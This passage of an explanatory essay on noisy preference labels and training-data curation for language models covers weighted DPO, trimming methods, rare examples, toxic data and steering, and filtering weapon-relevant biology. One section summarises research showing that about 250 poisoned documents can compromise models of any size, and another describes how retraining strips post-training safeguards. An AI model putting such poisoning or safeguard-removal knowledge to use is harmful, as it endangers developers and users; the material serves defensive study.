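| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
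| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

Ordinary DPO pushes hardest for the labels that are least plausible under the model, much as the most distant reading pulls hardest on a mean. With the weights, the push grows as labels become less plausible, then peaks and fades almost to nothing, as in Hampel's 25A. Whenever the reliability is above one half, *w* is larger than *p*, so even a label with a very low weight still pushes slightly in its own favour, though in practice the method comes close to deleting it. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' statement that a very low weight turns training towards the opposite choice.

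AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The method's weights raised the length-adjusted win rate of Mistral-7B trained with DPO from 28.5% to 35.5%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 40.8% to 44.1%. The method improved on the standard version in all eight combinations of two models and four training algorithms. In two of the eight, however, label smoothing, a simpler technique that assumes the same small chance of error for every label, did better.

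The seven-point gain for Mistral depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues tried eight combinations of starting reliability and updating speed. The combination they used in the main experiment scored 35.5%, and the other seven scored between 30.1% and 33.4%. All eight scored above the 28.5% baseline, but a developer who had fixed the settings without seeing the scores should probably have expected a gain of about three points.

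The method can also cancel or reverse a rater's influence. At a reliability of exactly one half, *w* equals *p*, and the rater's labels have no effect. Below one half, they push the model away from what the rater chose. That is reasonable for someone who clicks at random or has misread the scale. But the method estimates reliability from the model's own predictions, so, like Cai and Li's filter, it can treat a rater with unusual views as careless. When Cao and colleagues applied it to a data set with 227 identified raters, the win rate rose by 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama. The method rated most of the raters reliable and gave less weight to the labels of a substantial minority. The benchmark can't show whether those raters were careless or merely had different views. Cao and colleagues also warn that the method may fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, because it could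 then give more weight to the wrong labels.

The optimal transport method of Pan and colleagues is closer to trimming. The developer sets the share of the data that the reward model must fit, and the method matches that share of the labels with the model's predictions so that the paired texts and scores differ as little as possible overall. Unmatched data does not affect that round of training, but it can return in a later round. Least trimmed squares treats points far from a fitted line in much the same way.

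Pan and colleagues tested the method by reversing some labels in the training data and leaving the test labels alone. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error of the predicted scores fell from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063 with the new method. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it fell from 0.089 to 0.057. The best competing methods reached 0.066 and 0.062 respectively, achieving most of the improvement without optimal transport. The new method worked best when the share of data it left out was close to the share of reversed labels. A developer with real data doesn't know that share, and published estimates of it range from about 1% to nearly half.

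Artificial errors make a clean test because the researchers know which labels are wrong, but for the same reason they reveal little about sincere disagreement. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), which also gives suspect pairs less weight, uses a harder test in which the false labels all favour shorter replies. It describes the resulting ranking of pairs as an auxiliary signal, "not as a data-quality estimate".

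Another approach, as in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), keeps every label at full weight and corrects the training formula for an assumed error rate. In a simple case, suppose 74% of labels favour reply A and the developer believes that raters mark the wrong reply 20% of the time. The corrected figure is 90%, since 80% of 90 plus 20% of 10 is 74. If the raters made no mistakes and 26% of them really preferred B, the correction would shrink that minority to 10% without deleting any labels.

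### When a few examples matter a great deal

In these experiments, a small share of bad labels does limited harm. But an attacker can compromise a model by planting a small number of poisoned documents in its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 such documents compromised language models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Training on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

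If the number of documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant, the breakdown point of training shrinks towards zero as the data set grows. A filter has to find the attacker's documents specifically, because deleting a tenth of the data at random would leave about 225 of the 250 in place.

The number may not be constant for every kind of poison. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studied models trained on text mixed with gibberish or with passages that switch language. The models' sensitivity depended on their size and how far training had progressed.

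Rare examples can also be valuable. In 2020, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman gave a theoretical reason why a model may need to memorise examples that look like outliers. If the data contain many rare types of case, a training set will include just one example of some of them. Such an example looks much like an error because nothing else resembles it, but it may be the only one the model can learn from to handle similar cases later.

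Suppose 10% of the requests to a chatbot belong to 10,000 rare types, each making up one request in 100,000. In a training set of 100,000 examples, about 37% of these types will not appear, 37% will appear once and 26% will appear more than once. The model will have seen nothing similar for 3.7% of future requests. Deleting every example that has no close neighbour doubles that figure to 7.4%, though it removes fewer than 4% of the examples.

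Song and colleagues guarded against this by exempting the most isolated 1.5% of prompts from deletion. The exemption kept only 39 of the errors that Gemini had confirmed. Fully isolated prompts contained errors about as often as the rest (1.8% against 1.7%), so having no neighbours was not a sign of error in these data.

### Learning from unpleasant text

Some developers delete offensive text before they train a language model so that it will not learn to write that way. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this makes the model less toxic. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data.

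Before steering or DPO, the model's toxicity on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100 rose from 41.4 without 4chan posts in the training data to 49.5 when they made up 10% of it. The researchers then used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic text while it writes. Weak steering lowered toxicity to 36.3 in the model trained without 4chan posts and to 16.3 in the 10% model. DPO also worked better on the model trained with 4chan posts, lowering its toxicity to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the model trained without them.

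Stronger steering reduced toxicity further but made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The 10% model with weak steering was both less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text than the clean-data model with strong steering. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has seen many toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering can suppress it with less effect on anything else.

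With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% and rose again beyond that. The researchers added the posts without removing any clean text, so their results don't show that a developer with a fixed amount of training should replace clean text with the posts. The experiment covers only small models and one kind of unwanted behaviour. Still, the same data clearly made the models worse at one stage and better at the next, so a developer who judged the pruning before the final stage of training would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

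### Deleting text because of what it teaches

Developers may also delete accurate, well-written documents to keep a model from learning their contents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the relevant documents. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage.

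In another version, a trained classifier reviewed the documents that the list had caught in the final stage and cleared nearly half of them. The strict filter therefore has a high premium, in Anscombe's sense. But O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability, perhaps because they kept the total amount of training constant and the remaining text covered most subjects well. They excluded virology and medical genomics from their tests of ordinary knowledge because those subjects overlap with the dangerous material, so the tests don't measure what a medical researcher would lose.

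On open-ended questions, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. This resistance to retraining matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and retrain.

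Filtered models still answered dangerous questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but no combination withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. The researchers also tried adding documents with false biology, which is roughly equivalent to reversing a label instead of deleting it. This was no better than filtering alone and often increased the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

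These results are compatible with those on toxic text. A model has to recognise abuse to avoid it, and it could produce abuse from ordinary words anyway. It is much less likely to work out a specific laboratory fact it has never read.

Hacking seems to fall between the two, because it combines specialised knowledge with general programming skill. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes as an open-weight model in the class of 3 trillion parameters. Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. Moonshot said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The model may still have much of that ability, because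 hacking also draws on ordinary code, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model much less useful to programmers.
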